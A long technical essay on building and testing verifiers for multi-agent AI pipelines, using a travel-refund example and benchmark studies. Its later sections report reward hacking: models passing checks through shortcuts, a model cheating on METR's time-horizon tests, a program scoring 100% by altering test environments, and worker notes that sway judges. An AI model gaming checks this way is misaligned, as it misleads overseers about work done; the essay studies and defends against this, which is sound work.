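Even a verifier that queries the payment provider will sometimes be wrong. Before deciding where to put a check and what to do when it fails, a designer needs to know how much a pass is worth. Let p be the probability that the worker gets a job right, s the probability that the verifier accepts right work, and f the probability that it accepts wrong work. Right work that passes makes up ps of all jobs, and wrong work that passes makes up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

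$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

With p = 0.6, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.54/0.66, or 82%.

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by s/f. Here the multiplier is 3, so odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 2. Reducing f to 0.1 would raise the share of passed work that is right from 82% to 93%, while accepting every piece of good work would raise it only to 83%. In Li's customer-service test, the multiplier was about 1.4 for GPT-5 mini and 2.7 for Opus 5.5.

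### After each step, at hand-offs or at the end

If a worker gets each step of a five-step job right 90% of the time, and an error at any step spoils the result, then 0.9⁵, or 59%, of jobs come out right without checks. Adding a verifier after each step raises this to 84%, if the verifier accepts 95% of correct steps (s = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), and the worker repeats any rejected step until it passes. An accepted step is then right with probability 0.855/0.885, or 96.6%, and 0.966⁵ is 84%.

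The same verifier could run less often. In the table, rejected work restarts from the last accepted point, and the hand-off comes after step 2.

| Where the check runs | Finished jobs that are right | Worker steps per job | Checks per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| After each step | 84% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| At the hand-off and at the end | 83% | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| At the end only | 82% | 7.3 | 1.5 |
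| After each step and again at the end | 94% | 6.7 | 7.9 |

A single check at the end does almost as well as five along the way, but each rejection discards more work. Checking every step uses less compute than checking only at the end if a check takes less than about 40% of the compute of a step. The 94% in the last row holds only if the final check's errors are independent of the earlier checks' errors, which is unlikely if the same model reads the same notes twice.

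The table also gives the verifier the same error rates everywhere, but each position exposes different faults. A check on the booking agent's step can catch the wrong trip before another agent acts on it, but not a missing refund, because the booking agent was never supposed to issue one. A check at the hand-off from the payment agent to the messenger can query the refunds table before the messenger relies on the notes. Only a final check can cover every acceptance criterion, including the untouched June trip, but by then the email may have gone out.

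The travel company should therefore run a cheap query before each payment or email, and the full check at the end.

### Why retrying can mislead

The calculation above treats all tasks as equally hard. Suppose instead that a company has 1,000 easy tasks, on which the worker succeeds 95% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, on which it succeeds 10% of the time. The verifier has s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and every rejected task gets another attempt.

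| Attempt | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 945 | 285 | 77% |
| 2 | 169 | 175 | 49% |
| 3 | 51 | 111 | 32% |
| 4 | 25 | 71 | 26% |
| Total once every task has passed | 1,233 | 767 | 62% |

Most easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so 640 of the 770 tasks that go to a second attempt are hard. Each new attempt at a hard task has a 9% chance of producing right work that passes and a 27% chance of producing wrong work that passes. Retrying delivers more right work in total, but it adds wrong work faster. If a wrong refund costs the company as much as a right one is worth, the second attempt already produces a small net loss.

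Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They used the ordinary unit tests from two sets of short Python problems as the verifier, then ran much longer test suites to determine which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the longer suites more often. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were wrong.

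They also generated 200 attempts per problem on one of the sets and applied a penalty for each incorrect program that passed. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. But for some model families, including Code Llama, the false-acceptance rate rose only slowly with more attempts, and at low penalties many more attempts were worthwhile.

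The models are old, but the ceiling doesn't depend on their age, because more attempts can't remove wrong work that the verifier accepts. Much of the effect came from problems that had poor tests, so a company would do well to find the tasks where its check is weakest before raising the retry limit. Stroebl and colleagues gave the worker no feedback between attempts, and a worker that is told why its work failed may have a better chance on the next attempt.

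### What to do after a rejection

A rejection is evidence about the task as well as the work. In the example above, a task that has failed once has an 83% chance of being hard, and a task that has failed twice has a 96% chance. Unless something changes, a third attempt by the same worker would succeed only about 13% of the time.

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the work back with the evidence | The verifier found a specific fault | The worker fixes only that fault, or repeats an action that had already succeeded |
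| Give it to another worker | The first has failed twice or keeps making the same assumption | The new worker inherits the assumption from the notes |
| Change the plan | No step would meet the missing criterion, or two steps conflict | Results accepted under the old plan may no longer be valid |
| Ask a person | The criteria are unclear, the next action is irreversible, or the verifier is undecided | The person has too little evidence to decide |
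| Stop and report | The budget has run out or the task is impossible | Nobody takes over the unfinished job |

The payment agent can act on a verdict such as "No refund exists for this booking in the provider's records", but it would have to guess what was wrong from "task incomplete". Even with the specific verdict, it should query the records again before paying, because 105 of the 770 results rejected on the first attempt in the example were correct.

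Reassigning a task can help much more than having the same worker retry it. If a stronger worker succeeds on half of the hard tasks and matches the original worker on the easy ones, 80% of the work accepted on the second attempt is correct, compared with 49% when the same worker retries. VeriMAP retried first and then replanned.

A failure report should show the next person what the agents did, which criterion remains unmet and what evidence there is. For the Lisbon trip, it could read "booking cancelled, refund not issued, no email sent". A customer-service employee can finish the job from that in a minute, but would have to investigate what happened if the report were only "could not complete request".

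### Finding the agent at fault

Reassigning work or changing the plan requires knowing where the work went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not good enough for practical use.

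These results are from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. But they show why a harness shouldn't automatically rewrite an agent's prompt when a judge identifies that agent as the cause of a failure. If the judge picks the right step only 14.2% of the time, about six in seven repairs would start from the wrong step.

MARS, described earlier, limits the harm from a wrong guess by restoring the run at the suspected step and testing whether a change there helps. Operators can also look for trouble while the agents are still working. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict, one round ahead, whether a group of debating agents was about to go wrong. The model used changes in the agents' answers and confidence, but not the text of their messages. For premature consensus, where agents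 agree before they have checked the answer, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.57 for an LLM judge. Only 60% of its warnings of premature consensus were correct, and the warnings indicate when to step in but not which agent is responsible.

If the harness saves the environment state after every step, an executable check can often find the step that introduced an error without any judgement. It tests the state halfway through the run, then repeats this on whichever half contains the change from good to bad. A run of 64 steps needs only six checks. This would find the step that cancelled the June trip, provided the error stays in place once it appears. It doesn't work for a missing refund, because the refund is absent from the start. In that case, it is more useful to look at the hand-off where the refund was due.

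### Training a solver and a verifier together

A verifier can also learn to work with a particular solver. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of agents on maths problems. The solver proposes an answer, and the verifier accepts it or asks for another round. Both receive the same reward, based on whether the final answer is right.

The usual training method, GRPO, runs the same problem several times and compares each run's reward R with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ. It strengthens the behaviour in runs with a high value of (R − μ)/σ and weakens it in runs with a low one. In a multi-agent system, this can produce erratic updates because agents don't all take part in the same runs. For agent k, with mean reward $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over its own turns, the average squared size of an update grows roughly with

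$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For example, suppose nine of ten runs succeed, and one agent takes only two turns, one in the failed run and one in a successful run. Its mean reward is 0.5 while the group's is 0.9, and the ratio is (0.25 + 0.16)/0.09, or about 4.6. Dr. MAS compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own mean and standard deviation, which brings the ratio back to 1.

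Averaged over six maths benchmarks, a single Qwen3-8B agent scored 56.6%. A solver and verifier sharing the same model scored 57.8% when trained with ordinary GRPO and 62.3% with Dr. MAS, a new training method. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the same three setups scored 55.9%, 56.8% and 59.0%. Most of the gain appeared only with Dr. MAS. The pair could also take several rounds over a problem, so its higher scores may come from extra attempts rather than better checking.

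A second system answered questions by searching for documents. Its verifier decided whether there was enough evidence, then called either a search agent or an answering agent. When each role had its own Qwen2.5-7B model, the system learned under ordinary GRPO to stop calling the search agent. Its score fell to 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent, and Dr. MAS raised it to 43.8%. Feng and colleagues report an overall improvement of 15.2% on search relative to the GRPO scores, but about three-quarters of it comes from this one system's recovery. Still, the collapse shows that a verifier trained on final answers can learn to declare that it has enough evidence when it has none.

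### Voting instead of checking

If several agents do the same work, a pipeline could accept the answer that most of them give. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make the case for this. Their system, from the AI company Lyzr, breaks a job into small actions, has several models perform each one, and takes a vote. If each of n agents errs with probability e, n is odd, and the errors are independent, the chance that a majority errs is

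$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}e^k(1-e)^{n-k}.$$

With five agents and a 5% error rate, this is about 0.12%.

The result depends heavily on the agents erring independently. Suppose every agent misreads the wording of 2% of requests and the agents err independently on the rest, with each agent's overall error rate still 5%. A vote of five then fails about 2% of the time, seventeen times as often as the formula predicts, and adding agents can't reduce the rate below 2%. Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence by using different random seeds and models. Neither would help if all the agents read the same "accepted" message in a tool's output.

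They also assume that agents that make mistakes will rarely give the same wrong answer. That's reasonable for a refund amount, where one agent may calculate $668 and another $866. The assumption fails for the question "Is the job complete?", because it has only one wrong answer.

The claimed 14,700-fold improvement in reliability also calls for caution because it comes from dividing the 5% error rate by the target of 3.4 errors per million. Confirming such a low rate by observation would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error.

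Voting is still a sensible way to settle a calculation before anyone acts on it. But agents can't vote by each taking an action such as issuing a refund, because five agents would pay the customer five times.

### Discussion instead of checking

Agents that talk to each other could in principle correct errors that a vote would preserve. Pitre and colleagues tested this on 7,300 tasks, including finance, medicine, coding and ethics questions, and compared 3,211 failed debates that had lasted more than one round with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both the failures and the successes. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes, and persistent wrong framing in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Some of the gap in framing is unavoidable, because agents that keep misreading the question can hardly reach the right answer. Still,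 the equal rates of reasoning errors suggest that success depended more on correcting mistakes than on avoiding them.

Discussion helped on average. On the six non-coding datasets, the first-round majority was right in 39% of debates and the final answer was right in 56%. But groups that started with a wrong majority recovered only about a third of the time. Agents who were right when the majority was wrong changed the outcome in 5.8% of debates and failed to change it in 13.5%. On the ethics questions, discussion lowered the groups' accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%.

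The second round was critical because agents first saw each other's answers then. Groups that agreed too early were more likely to ignore corrections and tool results. Agents also became more confident when they were wrong, so confidence is a poor reason to end the debate.

Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving agents access to retrieved documents reduced them from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. So if agents disagree about the Lisbon refund, querying the payment provider is a better next step than another round of argument. The study used open-weight models and did not include tasks in which agents share files or other external state, so its percentages may not apply to a booking system.

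### How errors spread between agents

How agents exchange work may affect how far a mistake spreads. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared four multi-agent arrangements against a single agent on six benchmarks. They used the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They called this measure error amplification and set it at 1 for a single agent.

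| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 17.2 | 58% |
| Decentralised | By debating with one another | 7.8 | 263% |
| Hybrid | Under an orchestrator, with some direct messages | 5.1 | 515% |
| Centralised | Under an orchestrator that reviews their work | 4.4 | 285% |

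Kim and colleagues conclude that central review limits the spread of errors. Measured by task failures, however, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3, not 17.2. The independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks on average, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other coordination features.

The independent arrangement did not use voting, so its results are not evidence about voting. The orchestrator both divided the work and reviewed it, so the effect of the review is hard to isolate. The comparison is a reason not to combine unchecked outputs, but it is weak evidence for putting a verifier in any particular place.

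### When the data change during the check

All of this assumes that the data don't change while the verifier works, but they may if agents write at the same time. In Khan's tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on stale data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. He designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those results, so the figures show how much the risk can vary, not how common it is.

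One cause is a lost update, which Khan reproduced in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Two agents read the same record, each changes its own copy, and the later save erases the earlier one. In the travel pipeline, the payment agent might add the refund to a shared case record while the messenger is still working from an older copy. A check that runs between their saves would find the refund, but the messenger's save would then remove it.

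Comparing what an agent read with the current data, as described earlier, normally prevents this kind of error. But one common version makes the comparison only when an agent writes something, and in Khan's tests it let 3% of cases through on one workload. With this version, the comparison would never run for a verifier that only reads. The harness can fix this by treating the verdict as a write and refusing to save a pass if the data behind it have changed.

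A withdrawn verdict creates a similar problem. If a supervisor retracts a plan after other agents have started to act on it, their work needs to go too. Khan built a system that tracks which work depends on which decision, and it prevented the error in all 120 sessions in which a supervisor had retracted a plan. No such system can recall an email, so the final check for the cancelled trip has to come in two parts:

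1. Wait until every agent, subagent and background job has stopped, and block further changes to the booking and refund.
2. Check the booking, the refund and the customer's other trips against the same version of the data.
3. If they pass, let the messenger send the email.
4. Check the sent email, and only then mark the run as done.

If the bank can still reject the refund days later, the email should say only that the company has issued the refund, and the harness should schedule another query for the settlement date.

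### Spending the same money another way

Money spent on a verifier could instead pay for more attempts or a stronger worker. Suppose an attempt and a check each cost one unit. The table compares the earlier worker and verifier (s = 0.9, f = 0.3) with a vote among three attempts, assuming all wrong answers are the same.

| | Every task has a 60% chance | Half have 95%, half have 10% |
|---|---|---|
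| One attempt | 60% right, cost 1 | 52.5% right, cost 1 |
| Three attempts and a vote | 65% right, cost 3 | 51% right, cost 3 |
| Attempt and check until accepted | 82% right, cost 3.0 | 62% right, cost 3.9 |

The verifier beats the vote in both cases. On the mixed tasks, the vote does slightly worse than a single attempt because most votes on a hard task are wrong. A stronger worker that uses three units would be the better choice for the uniform tasks if it succeeded more than 82% of the time.

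The company may also prefer to stop at a rejection. With one attempt and one check per task on 100 uniform tasks, it gets 54 right results, 12 wrong ones and 34 known failures. A stronger worker that costs the same two units and succeeds 80% of the time gives 80 right results and 20 wrong ones. The verifier is worth choosing only if a wrong result costs more than 3.25 times what a right one earns. That threshold rises if the company pays someone to handle the 34 failures.

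A fair comparison runs every option on the same tasks and counts retries, false rejections and human help against each option. If an option makes several attempts, the choice between them must use only information that would be available in a live run. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which assumes a perfect verifier to pick the successful one. The final grading should use a check that none of the options had access to, and should count accepted but wrong work separately from failures the pipeline reported.

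Stroebl and colleagues treated the weaker worker's retries as free, which gave it more than an equal budget, and found that a single attempt by a stronger model could still do better. In Sun and colleagues' CyberGym test, the version with a verifier did better than the one without under the same time limit, but the two may have differed in cost.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, though the teams used more tokens. On financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. On a Minecraft crafting task, where each step depends on the last, the team scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. On everyday business tasks, the closest match to the travel pipeline, the team scored 62.1% and the single agent 62.9%. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks,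 but the statistical model behind that threshold explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results.

None of these studies compares a verifier, extra attempts and a stronger worker at the same cost. A travel company could run this comparison on a few hundred past cancellations in a test copy of its database. It should report easy and hard cases separately, because repeated attempts help on easy cases but mostly produce false acceptances on hard ones.

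## Testing the verifier

The calculations about where to place checks assumed that the travel company knows how often its verifier accepts incorrect work and rejects correct work. To measure these rates, the company needs runs whose outcomes it already knows. It gives them to the verifier without the outcomes, then calculates false acceptances as a share of the failed runs and false rejections as a share of the successful ones. It should separately count the runs that get no verdict.

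A single accuracy figure hides both rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeed.

| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "complete" | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Catches 90 of the 100 failures but rejects 135 good runs | 10% | 15% | 85.5% |

The first verifier is useless but has the higher accuracy. A fairer comparison is to average each verifier's accuracy on failed runs with its accuracy on successful runs, which gives 50% for the first and 87.5% for the second.

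### How little a small test proves

No false acceptances in 50 failed runs sounds reassuring. But a verifier with a true rate of 6% would still get through 50 failed runs without a mistake about 4.5% of the time (0.94 to the fiftieth power). At the usual 95% level, a clean result on n failed runs rules out only rates above

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 failed runs. They should come from many tasks, because fifty runs that all fail with the same missing refund mostly test one line of the check.

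Measured false-rejection rates need the same caution. *trajectory-judge* used a simulated refund desk, where a program planted one fault at a time in correct runs. A judge told to check every step flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but the two-sided 95% interval for its false-rejection rate extended to 3.6%. If that were the true rate and 5% of live runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct. Advani's word-counting classifier also lost precision because most of the runs it examined were sound.

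A verifier should be tested on both the faulty copy of a run and the clean original. In the same study, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged four kinds of fault at rates between 34% and 76%. None of these faults changed the reply, so the judge couldn't have detected them, and it flagged the clean originals just as often. A smaller judge flagged 99% of all the faults, but also every clean run. For both judges, subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the rate on the faulty copies leaves about zero.

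### What to put in the test set

For the cancelled trip, the test set needs at least five kinds of run.

| Kind of run | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work | The booking, refund and email are all in order | Pass |
| Correct work done in an unusual way | The agents issue the refund before cancelling, and look up the June trip without changing it | Pass |
| Work with one requirement removed | Everything is in order except that there is no refund | Fail |
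| Ordinary errors | The refund is $668, or the agents cancel the June trip | Fail |
| Work that imitates success | The case notes describe a completed refund check, but there is no refund | Fail |

The company can make most of these from past runs in a test copy of its database. To make the third kind, it replays a good cancellation and leaves out the refund call. It should also include real failures, since agents may fail in ways that nobody thought to plant. Anyone who labels the real runs should do so before seeing the verifier's verdict, because annotators in the Universal Verifier study changed their labels after seeing the verdicts there.

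### VerifierBench: can models write their own checks?

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used similar groups of cases to test checks written by language models. For each of 222 tasks, a model received the instruction and environment that a worker would get and wrote a program that returns PASS or FAIL. The researchers then ran these programs on a total of 4,993 hidden cases. These included each task's reference solution, valid variants of it, ordinary errors such as work with a part removed, and "attacks", which exploit gaps in a check or fabricate signs of success.

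The table shows six of the 19 models, all run in the same harness. The overall score weights tasks equally, and a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0. The other columns count every case equally.

| Model | Reference solutions accepted | Valid variants accepted | Ordinary errors accepted | Attacks accepted | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 64% | 5% | 11% | 62.1 |
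| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 67% | 15% | 20% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 68% | 12% | 20% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 56% | 1% | 1% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 56% | 13% | 20% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 23% | 22% | 4% | 6% | 10.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's checks look excellent when tested only on bad work, but they failed to accept about two in five reference solutions. Averaged over the 19 models, the checks accepted 79% of valid work on tasks that required the right tool calls, 40% on tasks that required fixing code, and 28% on tasks that required changing the state of an environment. The travel pipeline belongs to the last type.

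Most models did about as badly on the reference solutions as on unusual ones, so unusual solutions were not the main difficulty. In the records of nine models, 88–96% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every case of their task, good or bad. In a separate set of runs, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's checks did the same. Running each of these checks on a single correct solution would have revealed the problem.

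The models could test their checks while writing them, but often did so badly. In a banking task, GPT-6 Astra left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted tools, so its check rejected all nine correct cases. The model's own correct example didn't use that lookup, and the model ran out of test runs before the example passed. In other tasks, the model's examples did pass, but only because they stayed within restrictions that the task had never imposed.

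Yin and colleagues also tested their test set, and a company can do the same with its own. A verifier that passes everything should do badly on the set, and so should one that fails everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. Deleting any single condition from a good check should change the verdict on at least one case. For the travel company, that means removing the refund line from its program and confirming that the run without a refund now passes. If no verdict changes, the set is missing a case. Because of these and other tests, Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks. In 35 of those, the benchmark's software had counted skipped tests as passes.

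Each model wrote one check per task, so small differences between models may be noise. A person who reviewed the programs would probably catch some of the needless restrictions.

### Veritas: official tests that accept incomplete work

Checks that come with a benchmark have usually had expert attention, but they can still accept incomplete work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks, including DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks whose hand-written tests the researchers considered the strongest official verifiers they examined. For each DeepSWE task, they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch and ran the tests on what was left. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one reduced patch still received full marks.

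This is direct evidence that good tests can accept incomplete work. Some of the 36 cases may be harmless, though, because the researchers treat every reduced patch as incomplete, even if the removed block contained only documentation or a redundant change. When they removed single lines instead, the reduced patches got full marks on 50 tasks, and in at least 18 of those the missing line was a comment or documentation. For this reason, they rely on the figure for whole blocks.

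On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 cut or corrupted solutions. A manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, so only 10 exposed a real gap in the tests. A company that plants faults to test a verifier should also check by hand that each fault breaks the task.

For Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, a language model read the source code of 82 official verifiers and listed possible defects. The researchers didn't take its word for them:

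1. A program confirmed that the code the model cited existed. This left 715 of 723 findings.
2. A second model tried to refute each finding, and any doubt counted as a refutation. This left 158.
3. Where possible, the researchers turned a finding into a concrete solution and ran it against the real verifier. They counted the defect as confirmed only if the solution scored as predicted.

The researchers tested 70 findings and confirmed 36, which affected 27 tasks. Two predictions were wrong, one run failed, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in their set-up. One confirmed case concerned a program that sorts customer transactions. The verifier compared five totals but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

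The audit found that in 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks in $\tau^2$-bench, the official check accepted at least one near miss, such as a run without a required step. In another 24, all airline tasks, the database comparison gave the same result for a correct run and one that did nothing. Studies that take their labels from these checks, such as Advani's, may have counted some failed runs as successes.

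### What the generated verifiers achieved

Veritas is also a harness for writing verifiers. It extends OpenCode with a statement of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa and counted a missing verdict as an error.

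| Benchmark | Best ordinary harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau^2$-bench | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixes for real software faults) | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but each lead was smaller than the 0.083 difference between two runs of the same ordinary harness on $\tau^2$-bench. The researchers had also designed Veritas using the tasks from the first two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Codex did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

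Most of the remaining errors were false rejections. On Terminal-Bench, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of runs that had done nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Giving the model more information could make this worse if it didn't also have the nine principles. Removing only the principles lowered kappa on $\tau^2$-bench from 0.787 to 0.250, below the 0.563 of plain OpenCode, because the model added conditions that correct runs didn't meet. None of these verifiers is ready to approve refunds without supervision.

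### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct work

Official tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark, which OpenAI had cleaned up in 2024 by having three experts review each problem. For the audit, OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 problems from those that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138.

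They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of all the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that wasn't in the problem description, so correct fixes without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

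The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. The 82 or so flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that roughly 5–10% of the whole set is invalid, depending on how strictly one judges. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

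Companies can learn from how OpenAI chose what to review. A task that fails repeatedly may be hard, or its check may be wrong, and someone has to look at the rejected work to tell which.

### When the worker is rewarded for passing

All these error rates describe work already collected. They can stop applying once a worker is trained on the verifier's verdicts, or developers repeatedly revise the worker's prompt until more runs pass. Both processes favour any work that passes, including wrong work that the verifier accepts.

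A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, and one attempt in 1,000 uses a shortcut that always passes. Each round of training keeps the attempts that passed and teaches the worker to produce attempts like them in the same proportions. The shortcut's odds then grow twentyfold per round, so its share of attempts rises from 0.1% to 2%, then 29%, then 89%. A test on a few hundred ordinary runs before training could easily have missed the shortcut.

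Training a model against a verifier can produce reward hacking. Alibaba's Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed check stays reliable as the worker improves. The team trained coding models against software tests after closing the obvious loopholes. Some runs still found the answer without doing the intended work, and these passed more often than average. The team then filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored what the agent did during each run. On three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks passed through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The figures cover only shortcuts that the team could recognise, and the team introduced both measures together, so their separate effects are unclear.

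Shortcuts can also distort a measurement when nobody is training the model on that test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same harness.

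| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's work was the same in every row. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed still counts as success. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

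### Basic protections

The worker shouldn't be able to change the check or its result. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the agent's program runs under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the score. The harness stops the agent's processes before it calculates the score, and a test that doesn't run counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit in which a program that solved no tasks scored 100% on three well-known coding benchmarks because the official tests ran in an environment the worker could modify.

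Some of the cases should be hidden. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, holds back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. Someone should review any work that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Hidden cases become less useful over time if developers use the failures to improve the worker, so a company needs to replace them occasionally.

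The verifier should gather its own evidence, as one task in the *Veritas* study shows. The researchers took a bank agent's run and removed the step that recorded the customer's identity check. The conversation still contained her date of birth, and a verifier written in plain OpenCode accepted that as proof. The Veritas verifier looked for the record in the database and rejected the run. Its instructions were that nothing in the conversation may override the database when the database can settle a question.

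Finally, the verifier should treat anything the worker wrote as data. It should check a note such as "refund verified" as a claim, and it should not follow any instructions in the note. As described earlier, Advani and Subramanian each found that such text could sway some judges. Developers can prompt the judge to ignore it, but having a program compute the verdict is safer, as in Sun and colleagues' system.

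### What to monitor in use

A test set becomes outdated, so the company also needs to have people review random samples of accepted and rejected live runs. Suppose the verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 runs and rejects 200, and staff review 100 of each. They find that 5 of the accepted runs were wrong and 30 of the rejected runs were right.

| | Really right | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (800) | about 760 | about 40 |
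| Rejected (200) | about 60 | about 140 |

Only 5% of the accepted work is wrong, but the verifier accepted 40 of the 180 incorrect pieces of work, a false-acceptance rate of 22%. It rejected 60 of the 820 correct ones, a false-rejection rate of about 7%. Staff couldn't have calculated either rate by reviewing only accepted work. Five errors in 100 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the company should combine several months of results.

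Two other counts take almost no effort to collect. The first is accepted work that somebody later reopens, for example because a customer complains or the bank returns the refund. This count will be too low and biased, since a customer who received $686 twice may not report it. The second is rejected work that turns out to be correct when the next worker or a member of staff picks it up. If these cases cluster in one type of booking, the check for that type probably contains an unnecessary condition. Each confirmed error of either kind should go into the test set.

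The company should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the worker, the verifier's model or the software around them. A better worker may fail in ways that are harder to spot, as Li found with code patches. In *VerifierBench*, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from the common harness to Codex lowered its score from 52.9 to 26.2, while moving Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Code raised its score from 54.0 to 66.2. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge that had flagged 34–76% of faults it couldn't see flagged only 20–26% after an update to the program that ran the model, even though the prompt was the same.

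Before attributing different verdicts to a change in the verifier, the company should run the old version twice on the same cases. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks, even with identical input and a temperature of zero. If the old verifier is that unstable, the company needs several runs of both versions to tell whether the new one is worse.
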